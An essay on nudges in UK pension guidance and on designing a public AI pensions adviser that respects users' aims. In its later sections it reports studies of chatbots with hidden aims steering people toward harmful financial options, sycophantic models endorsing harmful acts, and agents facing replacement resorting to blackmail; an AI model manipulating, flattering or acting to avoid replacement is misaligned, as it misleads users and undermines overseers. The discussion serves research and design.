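A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. *The Stronger Nudge* (Farghly, Milward and colleagues, 2020) also uses this definition, which follows Thaler and Sunstein's. A £500 charge for taking a pension early isn't a nudge, because it changes the cost. Refusing to supply the withdrawal form isn't one either, because it removes an option.

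Several other kinds of influence are easy to confuse with nudges:

| Influence | How it works | For the 58-year-old with the £40,000 pot |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives facts | "Splitting the withdrawal over two tax years saves £1,946" |
| Persuasion | Gives reasons for one option | "I'd split it, because £1,946 is a lot to pay for having the money sooner" |
| Nudge | Changes the presentation | The form opens with a split withdrawal already filled in |
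| Friction | Adds a delay, question or extra step | The form opens only after three questions about scams |
| Manipulation | Gets round the person's judgement | "Hardly anyone your age takes the lot", with no figures behind it |

These overlap, since putting the £1,946 in large type at the top of the page both informs and nudges. Answering three questions takes two minutes and barely makes withdrawing harder, so this friction is also a nudge. A compulsory four-week wait is not a nudge, because it amounts to a refusal for someone with bailiffs due next week.

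Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. "Think how your daughter will feel when she has to pay your heating bill" hides nothing but relies on guilt, so it could be manipulative by Sunstein's definition and not by the other. A public adviser should avoid both kinds of manipulation. The pre-filled form is fairly innocent if users can see the setting and change it with one tap, but much less so if it works only because they don't notice the setting.

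Nudges also differ in purpose. Some are meant to make people stop and think, such as an offer to show the tax on each option before the form opens. Others are meant to steer people towards a particular outcome. The pre-filled form is one of these, and it has failed if the 58-year-old still takes all the money at once.

A neutral adviser can nudge people towards guidance. Nudging them towards an outcome is paternalistic unless they asked for it, for example by requesting a reminder to save. But a nudge towards guidance can also favour an outcome by accident. If a guidance appointment takes a fortnight to arrange and some people give up, their money stays in the pension, whatever the guider would have told them.

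### The Stronger Nudge trial

The Money and Pensions Service hired the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the UK government, to help develop a better way of offering Pension Wise and to test it. The pension providers Aviva, Hargreaves Lansdown, and Legal & General volunteered to take part. From October 2019 to February 2020, their staff took calls from customers over 50 who wanted to take money from a defined-contribution pension or ask how to. BIT randomly assigned call handlers to three groups, and callers reached a handler at random.

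Handlers in the control group did what they usually did, typically recommending Pension Wise and saying where to find it. In the second group, the handler explained the service and offered to book an appointment during the call. In the third, the handler offered to transfer the caller to Pension Wise, where an agent explained the service again and offered to book an appointment.

Farghly and colleagues left out the 27% of callers who said they had received guidance or advice in the past year. These are the results for the other 4,135:

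| | Usual signpost | Handler books | Transfer to Pension Wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,825 | 1,175 | 1,135 |
| Booked an appointment within six weeks | 3.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Share of those bookings attended | 89.5% | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Attended an appointment within six weeks | about 3% | about 11% | about 11% |

The nudge therefore led about eight more people in every hundred to go to an appointment. This is a large effect for a few sentences on the telephone, and far too large to be due to chance. But 89 in every hundred callers who were nudged still did not go to one.

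The script told callers that booking an appointment was "the next step in the process", that they were entitled to it, that it was free and that earlier customers had liked it. It also saved them the trouble of booking. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, and nearly all the handlers reported adapting the script anyway. The "next step" wording is the most troubling part because the appointment was optional, and some callers may have booked because they thought they had to.

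The trial's two main outcomes were whether people booked an appointment and whether they attended one within six weeks. It did not measure what people did with their pensions afterwards, so it does not show whether the extra appointments led to less tax, fewer scams, better annuities or fewer regrets. It also does not show whether those who attended understood their options better than they would have otherwise.

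The most common reason people gave for declining was that they already knew enough, cited by 41% of those who declined in the second group and 35% in the third. BIT also interviewed 18 customers. Those who felt they knew the most tended to turn the appointment down. Those who felt they knew the least did too, often because they believed they had only one option, which a guider would have corrected in the first few minutes. Eighteen interviews can't establish a pattern, but if this one is real, the nudge worked best on people who felt they knew a moderate amount and failed to reach many of those who most needed guidance.

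### What the law required of providers

Ministers took the trial as proof that the nudge worked. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Stronger nudge to pensions guidance* (2020) promised to put the nudge into law and said that opting out "should not be onerous". The trial had shown that opting out didn't need to be difficult, and if it were, people might attend an appointment only because that was easier, and not pay attention.

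The final rules, which took effect on 1 June 2022, were stricter for some people. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government response* (2022), the trustees of an occupational pension must refer members to Pension Wise, explain it and offer to book an appointment. They can't proceed with a withdrawal until the member says they have had the guidance or opts out. The member normally has to opt out in a separate communication, such as a call or form, used only for that purpose. Someone who has had Pension Wise guidance or regulated advice on the withdrawal in the past year doesn't need the separate opt-out, and trustees must accept the member's statement that they have had it.

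The FCA's rules for personal pensions let customers opt out in the same communication in which they first contact the provider, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Opting out can therefore be easier for one person than for another with an identical pot, because their pensions have different legal forms. BIT never tested the separate opt-out. Many respondents to the government's consultation thought it would frustrate members and cost firms money for too little benefit, while others thought that without it, opting out would become the easiest option.

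Take-up has remained low. The consumer organisation Which? reports that a Pension Wise appointment preceded just under 11% of first withdrawals in 2024–25, or about 103,500 pots. This figure is not comparable with the trial's 11%, because the trial counted callers and left out people who had recently had help. The FCA's *Retirement income market data 2024/25* shows that regulated advice preceded 30.6% of first withdrawals. Some withdrawals may have followed both guidance and advice, so at least 58% followed neither.

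For many of them this may not matter much. Lanyon reports in *Pension withdrawals surge to £91 billion* that people completely cashed in nearly half of the pots they first opened in 2025–26, but most of those cashed-in pots held less than £10,000. Annuities are more worrying because buyers can't normally reverse the purchase. Brearley (2026) quotes a retirement specialist at the wealth manager Quilter in *Demand for annuities rises but absence of advice a concern, experts warn*, who says that more than half of buyers still have neither advice nor guidance.

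### Letters and emails that did less

The same idea does much worse by post. *Testing retirement communications* (Adams and Ernstsone, 2018) describes two trials that the FCA ran with pension providers. In the first, about 3,000 customers got the pre-retirement pack that firms must send, which ran to 69 pages. One version had a prominent box about Pension Wise on the covering letter. Another had an extra page where customers could write down an appointment or sign to say they didn't want one. Neither had a detectable effect on use of Pension Wise, which stayed at around 10%.

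The second trial covered almost 4,000 customers of another firm. Some of them got a one-page reminder a few weeks after the pack. Of those sent a plain reminder, 8% rang the number on it, compared with 12% of those whose reminder said an appointment was available. Customers who got the appointment version were also more likely to contact their provider within four weeks, but the difference disappeared over the full observation period because the letter had mostly brought forward calls that people would have made anyway.

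Adams and Ernstsone also checked whether people moved their pension to another firm, a rough sign of shopping around, and found no effect in either trial. This doesn't show that guidance fails to change behaviour, because the first trial could reliably detect only a change of about five percentage points. If four more people in a hundred rang Pension Wise and half of them then switched, switching would rise by only two points. Measuring how guidance affects pension choices would require a much larger trial, or one that got many more people into appointments.

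The weakest result came from a trial at Royal London, a mutual insurer (Eno-Amooquaye, Hardy and colleagues, *Smarter Signposting*, 2021). The trial used customer records to find about 87,000 people who were saving too little, and sent each of them one of three letters or emails. One stressed the firm's duty of care, another the personal nature of the message, and the third the need to act now. Only 240 people, or about 0.3%, took guidance by telephone (the evaluation gives 0.2%), and no message did better than another. Every customer got a message, so the trial can't show how many of the 240 would have phoned without one.

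Timing and ease probably explain much of the roughly fortyfold difference in effect between the conversation and the letter. The Royal London customers were aged 22 to 70, and most had no pension decision to make that month. The callers in the Stronger Nudge trial had already phoned about their pension, and the handler could book an appointment on the spot. A public chatbot would have both advantages whenever a user asked how to withdraw a pension, though it would not reach people who never ask.

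### Defaults in saving and in retirement

The most powerful nudge in pensions is the default, which is what happens to people who do nothing. Since 2012, UK employers have had to enrol most workers aged 22 or over in a pension unless they opt out. For someone earning £30,000, contributions are at least about £1,900 a year, including the employer's share and tax relief. Jonathan Cribb and Carl Emmerson (2016) estimated in *What Happens When Employers Are Obliged to Nudge?* that automatic enrolment raised pension membership among eligible private-sector employees by 37 percentage points, to 88%.

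Long-run estimates suggest that automatic enrolment raises retirement savings less than the increase in membership implies. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and colleagues followed nine American workplace plans and accounted for job changes. Many people leave before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and many cash in their savings when they leave. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income, or £180 a year for someone on £30,000. The British effect may well be larger, because people here generally can't cash in a pension before 55.

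They can borrow, however. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, John Beshears and colleagues (2024) measured this effect using the policy's staggered introduction among small UK employers. Each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, so new borrowing offset about a fifth of the new saving. Yet loan defaults fell slightly and credit scores rose, so most people don't seem to have got into financial trouble.

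The UK also plans a default for taking money out of pensions. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 became law on 29 April and requires occupational schemes to offer a "default pension" that pays a regular income. According to the law firm CMS, this will apply unless the member chooses something else, and the FCA must make equivalent rules for workplace personal pensions. The government intends most savers to have to decide only when to start and whether to stay in the default, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

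None of this is in force for savers yet. The Department for Work and Pensions' timetable, *Workplace pensions* (July 2026), planned a consultation for the autumn. The Pensions Regulator expects the duties to begin in the second half of 2029 for large multi-employer schemes and group personal pensions, and a year later for other schemes. The stronger nudge to Pension Wise will stay.

A regular income suits people who would otherwise spend their pension pot too quickly or never touch it, but it suits some people badly, such as those with expensive debts. At 4% a year, a rate often cited as safe, a £40,000 pot pays £1,600 a year. Someone with a £6,000 debt at 25% would pay £1,500 of that in interest. An adviser could catch this case by asking about debts before describing the default. It would also have to explain that the scheme chose the default for members in general, or users may take it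 for a personal recommendation.

### How well nudges work and whether they help

Researchers disagree about how much nudges do on average. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a typical nudged person would do more of the desired behaviour than about 67% of people who were not nudged. But journals prefer striking results, and studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) adjusted the same data for this in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, and the average fell to 0.04 standard deviations. The typical nudged person would then do more of the desired behaviour than only about 52% of people who were not nudged.

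In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the bias from selective publication by obtaining all the eligible trials run by two large American nudge units, published or not. Across these 126 trials, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounted for about 70% of the difference.

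The nudge units' average effect of 1.4 percentage points is the best guide to what an ordinary message from a public body will achieve. Most of their trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, so the average is of little use for estimating the effect of defaults. It also combines very different nudges, so it doesn't predict the effect of any particular one. Farghly and colleagues report an effect over eight times the nudge units' average, using a standardised measure of the gap between two percentages. In percentage points, it is nearer six times the average (8 for attendance against 1.4).

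A nudge that changes behaviour may still leave people worse off. In *Side Effects of Nudging* (2021), Paolina Medina studied reminders to pay credit card bills in a Brazilian personal finance app. The reminders cut late-payment fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees by 9%, because some people overdrew their bank accounts to pay the card. If she had measured only late fees, the reminders would have looked like a clear success.

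A nudge can shift average behaviour in the right direction and still do harm. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2022), tested labels about cars' fuel economy and about sugary drinks. The labels shifted average behaviour the way officials would want, but may have lowered welfare because they did not change the behaviour of the right people.

A warning can reduce people's average error while increasing total harm. Suppose Ann is about to withdraw £6,000 more from her pension than she would if she understood the consequences, and Bill is about to withdraw the right amount. A frightening warning has no effect on Ann but makes Bill withdraw £4,000 too little. The average error falls from £3,000 too much to £1,000 too much, but if harm grows with the square of the error (in thousands of pounds), total harm rises from 36 to 36 + 16 = 52. Interviews from the Stronger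 Nudge trial give some reason to fear this pattern, since the people who felt they knew least were among those who declined.

### What changes in a conversation

Call handlers in the trial had one script, whereas a chatbot can write a new one for each user. If someone mentions a sister in Australia, it could say that an appointment would help them work out how much of their pot they can spend on visiting her. This is a nudge, but it is also a relevant fact that a leaflet couldn't supply. The chatbot could also use someone's remark that their mother ran out of money, but that would be much closer to manipulation.

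A chatbot can also bring up the appointment in every conversation, in different words each time, whereas a letter arrives once. Its operator can test hundreds of wordings on thousands of users and keep whichever produces the most bookings. If that wording leads people to think the appointment is compulsory, the service will be misleading them even though nobody intended it to.

Influence is harder to see in a conversation than on a form. Everyone who opens a form gets the same pre-filled box, and a journalist can photograph it. In a conversation, an AI adviser may influence users by writing three sentences about one option and only one about another, as the models that steered towards their own opinions did. Each user sees only their own reply and has nothing to compare it with.

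Experiments suggest that a chatbot's hidden aims can strongly affect what people choose. Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss set scenarios with one of three chatbots. In the financial scenarios, 35.8% of participants moved towards a harmful option after talking to a chatbot that was trying to help them, compared with 62.3% after talking to one with a hidden aim. Giving the chatbot with a hidden aim a list of psychological tactics did not increase the share (59.6%), so a model needs little instruction to steer people this way. But people may be more careful with their own pensions than they were in these scenarios.

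*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment, with real money at stake, in which a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose a right or a wrong answer. They followed the model's advice 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9%, although the human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The model raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. The same persuasive ability could therefore help or harm a pension saver, depending on what the operator had asked the model to do.

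Studies disagree on how much AI gains in persuasiveness by tailoring its arguments to the individual. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) ran online debates. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that tailoring made little difference. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to pack in facts had much larger effects, but where they made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

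The larger study deserves more weight, but we can learn little from either about a public adviser, which might know someone's debts, health and family as well as their age. Both studies also measured opinions on public issues, which people can change without acting differently. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what current models can do. A public body should worry most about the loss of accuracy. An operator that rewards its adviser for getting people into appointments should check whether the adviser also makes more factual errors.

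### Whether a nudge survives disclosure

Thaler and Sunstein's main safeguard against manipulation is a publicity condition, which they take from Rawls. A government should not use a nudge that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. Luc Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, pointed out that officials can meet this condition in general by announcing that they use a certain type of nudge, but a person may still not notice when it is used on them. He wanted a watchful person to be able to spot each instance.

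The Stronger Nudge easily passes the general test, because Parliament debated the policy, ministers explained that they wanted guidance to seem a normal part of taking a pension, and BIT published the script. But the caller who heard that an appointment was "the next step in the process" knew none of this. Disclosing the nudge to that caller would have meant adding something like "You don't have to do this, but we encourage everyone to."

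Telling people about a default mostly doesn't spoil its effect, though designers often fear it will. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their care at the end of life, with one option already selected. Telling them about the default, and that it might influence them, did not significantly weaken its effect. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) tested a default on people deciding how much real money to give to climate protection. Disclosing the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change its effect.

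Designers can therefore disclose a default and keep most of its benefit. But if a default works just as well on people who know about it, disclosure isn't enough to protect them. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that people thought a disclosed default was fairer but stuck with it just as often. Prompting people to express their own preferences did weaken the default. An adviser can easily do this by asking users what the money is for before showing them the default pension. It can then explain who chose the default and why.

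These experiments tested defaults that people could see and understand, so they don't show that a misleading sentence would still work once corrected. An operator could test this by giving half its users the trial's wording and half a version that explicitly states the appointment is optional. Suppose 14% book after the first and 9% after the second. Some of the five-point difference might come from people who took "optional" to mean "unimportant", and a better explanation could persuade them to book. The rest would come from people who booked because they thought they had no choice, and a public service should be willing to lose those bookings.

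## Following the user's own aims

A user-directed adviser is designed to ask people what they want their money for and help them achieve it. But "the user's aims" can mean what people ask for, their reasons for asking, or the reasons they would have if they thought for longer, and these may differ.

### Instruction, aim and reflective aim

A user's instruction is what they ask for, and their aim is why they ask for it. Their reflective aim is the aim they would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter through.

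Suppose the 58-year-old tells the adviser to withdraw the whole £40,000 because a roofer has quoted them £20,000. An adviser that follows the instruction fills in the form for £40,000. The user pays £7,946 in tax and has £12,054 left after paying the roofer.

An adviser that follows the user's aim works out how much they must withdraw to end up with £20,000. On withdrawals of up to about £27,000, this person keeps 85p of every pound, because a quarter is tax-free and they pay 20% on the rest. They therefore need to withdraw about £23,530. If they leave the other £16,470 until the next tax year, they will get £14,000 of it, instead of the £12,054 they would get by withdrawing it this year as well.

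Now suppose that after a month's thought the user would decide to sell the house and move nearer to their daughter, and would no longer want a new roof. An adviser that followed this reflective aim would discourage the withdrawal, but the user hasn't done that thinking yet, so the adviser can only guess what they would decide.

The adviser has to guess to some extent even at the user's ordinary aim. The user may want all the money out because they don't trust the provider, and the roof may just be the part they mentioned. The adviser should therefore suggest £23,530 and explain why, but it shouldn't quietly change the figure on the form.

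The adviser can also ask, "Do you expect to stay in the house?" If the question changes the user's mind, the adviser can follow the new aim. Following a reflective aim becomes paternalism when the user has not adopted that aim, for example if the adviser holds back the form because it predicts that the user will want to move. The adviser then substitutes its own judgement for the user's, which is what Shiffrin objects to, and also attributes that judgement to the user. An official could defend pressuring people into almost anything by claiming "You would agree with me if you thought about it", because the claim is hard to disprove.

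The exception is a user who has asked to be pushed. If someone says, "Make me wait a week if I ever ask for all of it in a panic," the adviser follows their instruction by imposing the delay. They may still object when the time comes, and the adviser must again deal with inconsistent preferences.

### The case for following users

A decision about your own life is valuable partly because you made it. Someone who spends part of their pension on visiting their sister in Australia may have less at 80, but that will be the result of their own plan. A neutral adviser also leaves the decision to the user, but it doesn't help them carry it out. People who know what they want but can't work out the tax or fill in the form have less control over their own lives. A user-directed adviser can do that work for them.

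Users also know things that the adviser doesn't. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Under a user-directed design, the user therefore judges how miserable another winter under a leaking roof would be, and the adviser explains the tax bands. The adviser need not accept the user's factual beliefs. If someone wants to empty their pension because they think the government is about to confiscate it, the adviser should correct the mistake before helping with the withdrawal.

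The economist Robert Sugden, who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, has an argument that works even for people who don't know what they want. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people. In its simplest form, his opportunity criterion holds that adding to a person's options is good for that person, whatever they would choose and however inconsistent their choices are. Sugden addresses his proposals to citizens who might agree to them for mutual benefit, whereas most welfare economists address an imaginary official who wants to do good. He also thinks people can take responsibility for all their choices over time, even if those choices are inconsistent. On this view, someone who plans to wait for a larger sum and then takes the smaller one made both choices, and nobody has to work out which was the real one.

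An adviser that followed Sugden would tell users about options they hadn't heard of, make each option easy to take up, and point out when one choice would rule out others. Someone who withdraws £23,530 can still take the rest next year or leave it where it is, but someone who withdraws everything can't easily put it back, because of the £10,000 limit on later contributions that earn tax relief.

Sugden's criterion is less useful when a user asks which option to take, because it is a standard for institutions, not a method of choosing. It is also hard to apply to people who want fewer options, such as the user who asked not to hear about the cash because they would squander it. Sugden thinks such people are rarer than behavioural economists tend to assume.

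### Helping someone who has not made up their mind

Many users have no settled aim to follow. Doctors have long had the same problem with patients. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, 1992) describes four ways of handling it, which differ mainly in what the doctor assumes about the patient's values.

| Model | The doctor's assumption | A pensions adviser on the same model |
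|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient would agree about what is best | "Leave the pot alone until you stop work" |
| Informative | The patient already knows their own values | "Here is the tax on each option. Which would you like?" |
| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear or in conflict | "You want the roof done, but you keep coming back to your daughter's deposit. Have I got that right?" |
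| Deliberative | Discussion can improve the patient's values | "I think you should give more weight to being secure at 80, and here is why" |

The Emanuels illustrated the models with a recently divorced 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer and has just gone back to work. An informative doctor gives her the survival figures and side effects for each treatment. An interpretive doctor also asks about her life, and may tell her that she seems torn between fighting the cancer and getting on with her new life. She can reply that this is wrong, or that she hadn't seen it that way before. The doctor then explains which treatment fits the priorities she has recognised as her own.

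A pensions adviser can similarly ask what the money is for, describe any conflict it notices, and show how each option would affect each aim. It might explain, for example, that spending £20,000 on the roof leaves about £14,000 for the daughter's deposit if she can wait until the next tax year. The user still has to decide whether the roof matters more, but no longer has to choose between six pension products.

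The Emanuels warned that a doctor following this model may impose their own values while claiming to put the patient's into words, and that a frightened patient may accept the description too easily. A chatbot could do this to thousands of people, for instance by describing every wish to spend money as a worry about the future. Testers could check for it by describing the same mixed feelings to the adviser in different orders and seeing whether its summaries always favour the same option.

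The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, in which the doctor acts as a friend or teacher and argues for certain health-related values. This model is harder to justify for a government chatbot, since a public body shouldn't use its authority to push a contested view of how to live. The interpretive model suits the chatbot better, though a user who asks for an argument about whether to help their daughter should be able to get one.

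### When the adviser only agrees

An adviser meant to follow the user's aims may become sycophantic instead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. These included everyday requests for advice, 2,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. On average, they sided with the Reddit poster in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

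Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute described in writing and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received replies that disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received replies that agreed.

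A plain, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect on people's judgement, and neither did the other obvious safeguard, the belief that the reply came from an AI. People who believed this trusted the reply less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. This is a problem for neutral advisers, because someone who says they are cashing in their pension and gets an even-handed account of how to do it may think the government approves.

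The study measured intentions after disputes, not financial decisions, and developers have since replaced models it tested, such as GPT-4o. But it shows how an operator could go wrong. A person who describes a quarrel with a friend usually wants to keep the friend, so a chatbot that just takes their side fails to serve that aim. An operator that judged the chatbot by users' immediate ratings would reward this failure.

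### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in ordinary use. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it moved someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale.

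Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment less often. When they included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% in those about health, but below 1% in those about software development.

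There were also signs of actual harm. In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 270 (0.018%), they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the words "It wasn't me." The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back and say so.

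Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. But ratings were above average where users had adopted a false belief, since people can't mark down an answer for an error they don't know about.

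The measure of disempowerment potential is too harsh on user-directed advisers. Someone who regularly asks "What should I do?" is rated at moderate risk or worse, although a pensions adviser exists partly to answer that question. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone needn't be disempowering, and people hardly lose self-government by letting software work out a tax bill. For value judgements, the best score goes to an AI that helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, which is close to what the interpretive doctor does. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how an adviser should follow users' aims than for deciding whether it should follow them.

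They are a reason for a public service not to rely on a satisfaction score at the end of the chat. The operator could instead contact a sample of users six months later, ask what they did with the money and whether they would do it again, and check what they understood about the tax.

### The rules that come with the model

A public body that rents a model also takes on rules that someone else wrote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is used in training. Under it, Claude should consider both a person's instruction and the deeper aim behind it, and care about their long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic". If someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should treat the decision as theirs.

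The reflective aim has a smaller role. Askell and Carlsmith accept people's reliance on Claude if they "would endorse" it "on reflection". Claude should therefore fill in a pension form for someone who asks, unless they have said that they want to learn how. It should also avoid needless warnings, moralising, and overly cautious, unhelpful answers to financial questions. If Claude behaves as intended, which Anthropic admits it might not, a pensions adviser built on it would be user-directed by default, with some honest warnings.

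As the operator, the public body can change this within limits. Anthropic lets operators narrow what Claude does without giving a reason, as long as there could plausibly be a legitimate one. The Money and Pensions Service could therefore forbid recommendations, though Claude should still tell users that it can't help with that here, so they can look elsewhere. But an operator may not make Claude create false urgency or withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. An instruction never to mention that people can take their whole pension pot in cash would probably break this rule, even if the officials who wrote it only wanted to protect people.

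OpenAI reaches a similar position by ranking instructions. The *Model Spec* (2025) puts a few fixed rules first, then OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of whoever builds the service, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that the context alone can override. OpenAI tries to put as many rules as it can at this last level, partly to avoid paternalism. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if OpenAI's models obeyed only instructions that fitted the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. For example, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the idea.

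Because the builder's instructions outrank the user's, a public body could make such a model fairly paternalistic. OpenAI gives builders this freedom on the assumption that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. That may hold for a shopping assistant, but a government service can restrict its users too much without going out of business. It would need some other check, such as publishing its instructions.

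No operator can write instructions for every case, and the model follows its developer's rules in the rest. This already matters in Britain. Anthropic has announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with employment. The assistant is meant to give "tailored advice", which the existing GOV.UK Chat may not do. If someone tells it they want to leave a steady job to train as a tattooist, and the department's instructions don't cover this, Anthropic's view of risky personal ventures will probably shape the reply.

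A public body could write its own rules for an open model. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, adapted Claude's constitution and used it to retrain Qwen 3.6-27B, a model from a different company. The model generated its own training exercises from the rules and graded its own answers. In tests where an AI agent faced replacement, the rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On a sycophancy test, in which a user challenged the model's answers, the share of questions it ended up answering correctly rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The retraining therefore had less effect on sycophancy, the fault that matters most here, though the model had less room to improve on that test.

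### Building respect for autonomy into the objective

Standard training may not correct the problem either. Developers often train a model using a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these predictive models on 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

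Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried making autonomy an explicit part of the objective. They score each possible reply with a utility function:

U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Autonomy measures how well the reply supports the user's own decision-making. Dependency measures the risk that it makes them rely on the system, and coercion measures the risk that it pressures them. One extra point of coercion lowers a reply's score about as much as 3.6 extra points of supportiveness would raise it. A warm reply that uses guilt should therefore score lower than a cooler one that doesn't.

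Their system relies mainly on choosing between replies rather than retraining the model that writes them. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes five candidate replies to each message. For one of them, the system makes the wording less varied the more vulnerable the user seems. Four classifiers then score the candidates, and the user gets the one with the highest utility.

To test their approach, Manir and Oates made a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic conversations covering problems such as users who keep seeking reassurance, overprotective advisers, and pressure presented as care. On 200 test conversations, their approach had an average utility of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.34 for a version trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

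About 0.20 of the 0.25 came from lower coercion scores, meaning that the system put less pressure on people. The autonomy score, which measures how well it helps people decide for themselves, barely moved, from 3.79 to 3.81.

The same classifiers apparently chose the replies and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from quirks in their scoring. In the only human check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's reply in 14. Random choices would favour the new system at least that often more than a quarter of the time.

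The formula also has no term for whether the user gets the help they came for. A reply could leave the 58-year-old entirely free to decide, put no pressure on them and still get the tax on £23,530 wrong. A pensions service would have to add accuracy and usefulness to the formula and decide how much weight to give each relative to the existing terms. Those weights would be value judgements, but the service could publish them for debate, which it can't do with habits a model has picked up in training.

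## Requests that put the user at risk

An adviser that serves its users' aims will sometimes get requests that look dangerous for the user, such as help with putting their savings into a friend's business, refusing an operation or giving their money away. The right reply depends on why the choice looks too risky. The user may be mistaken about a fact, comfortable with risk, short of money or ill.

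### Four reasons a choice looks too risky

Suppose a friend invites the user to help fund a market stall, with an even chance of gaining £3,000 or losing £2,000. On average the user comes out £500 ahead (half of £3,000 minus half of £2,000). An adviser might still have reason to worry:

| Why the choice looks too risky | What the user might say | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the odds | "He's done this before, so it can't really fail" | Correct the belief and ask again |
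| Taste for risk | "It could easily go wrong, but I'd like to have a go" | Help |
| Inability to bear the loss | "The £2,000 is my rent money" | Show what losing would mean and look for a smaller stake |
| Impaired capacity to decide | "I haven't slept for four days and I can't lose" | Slow down and bring in a person |

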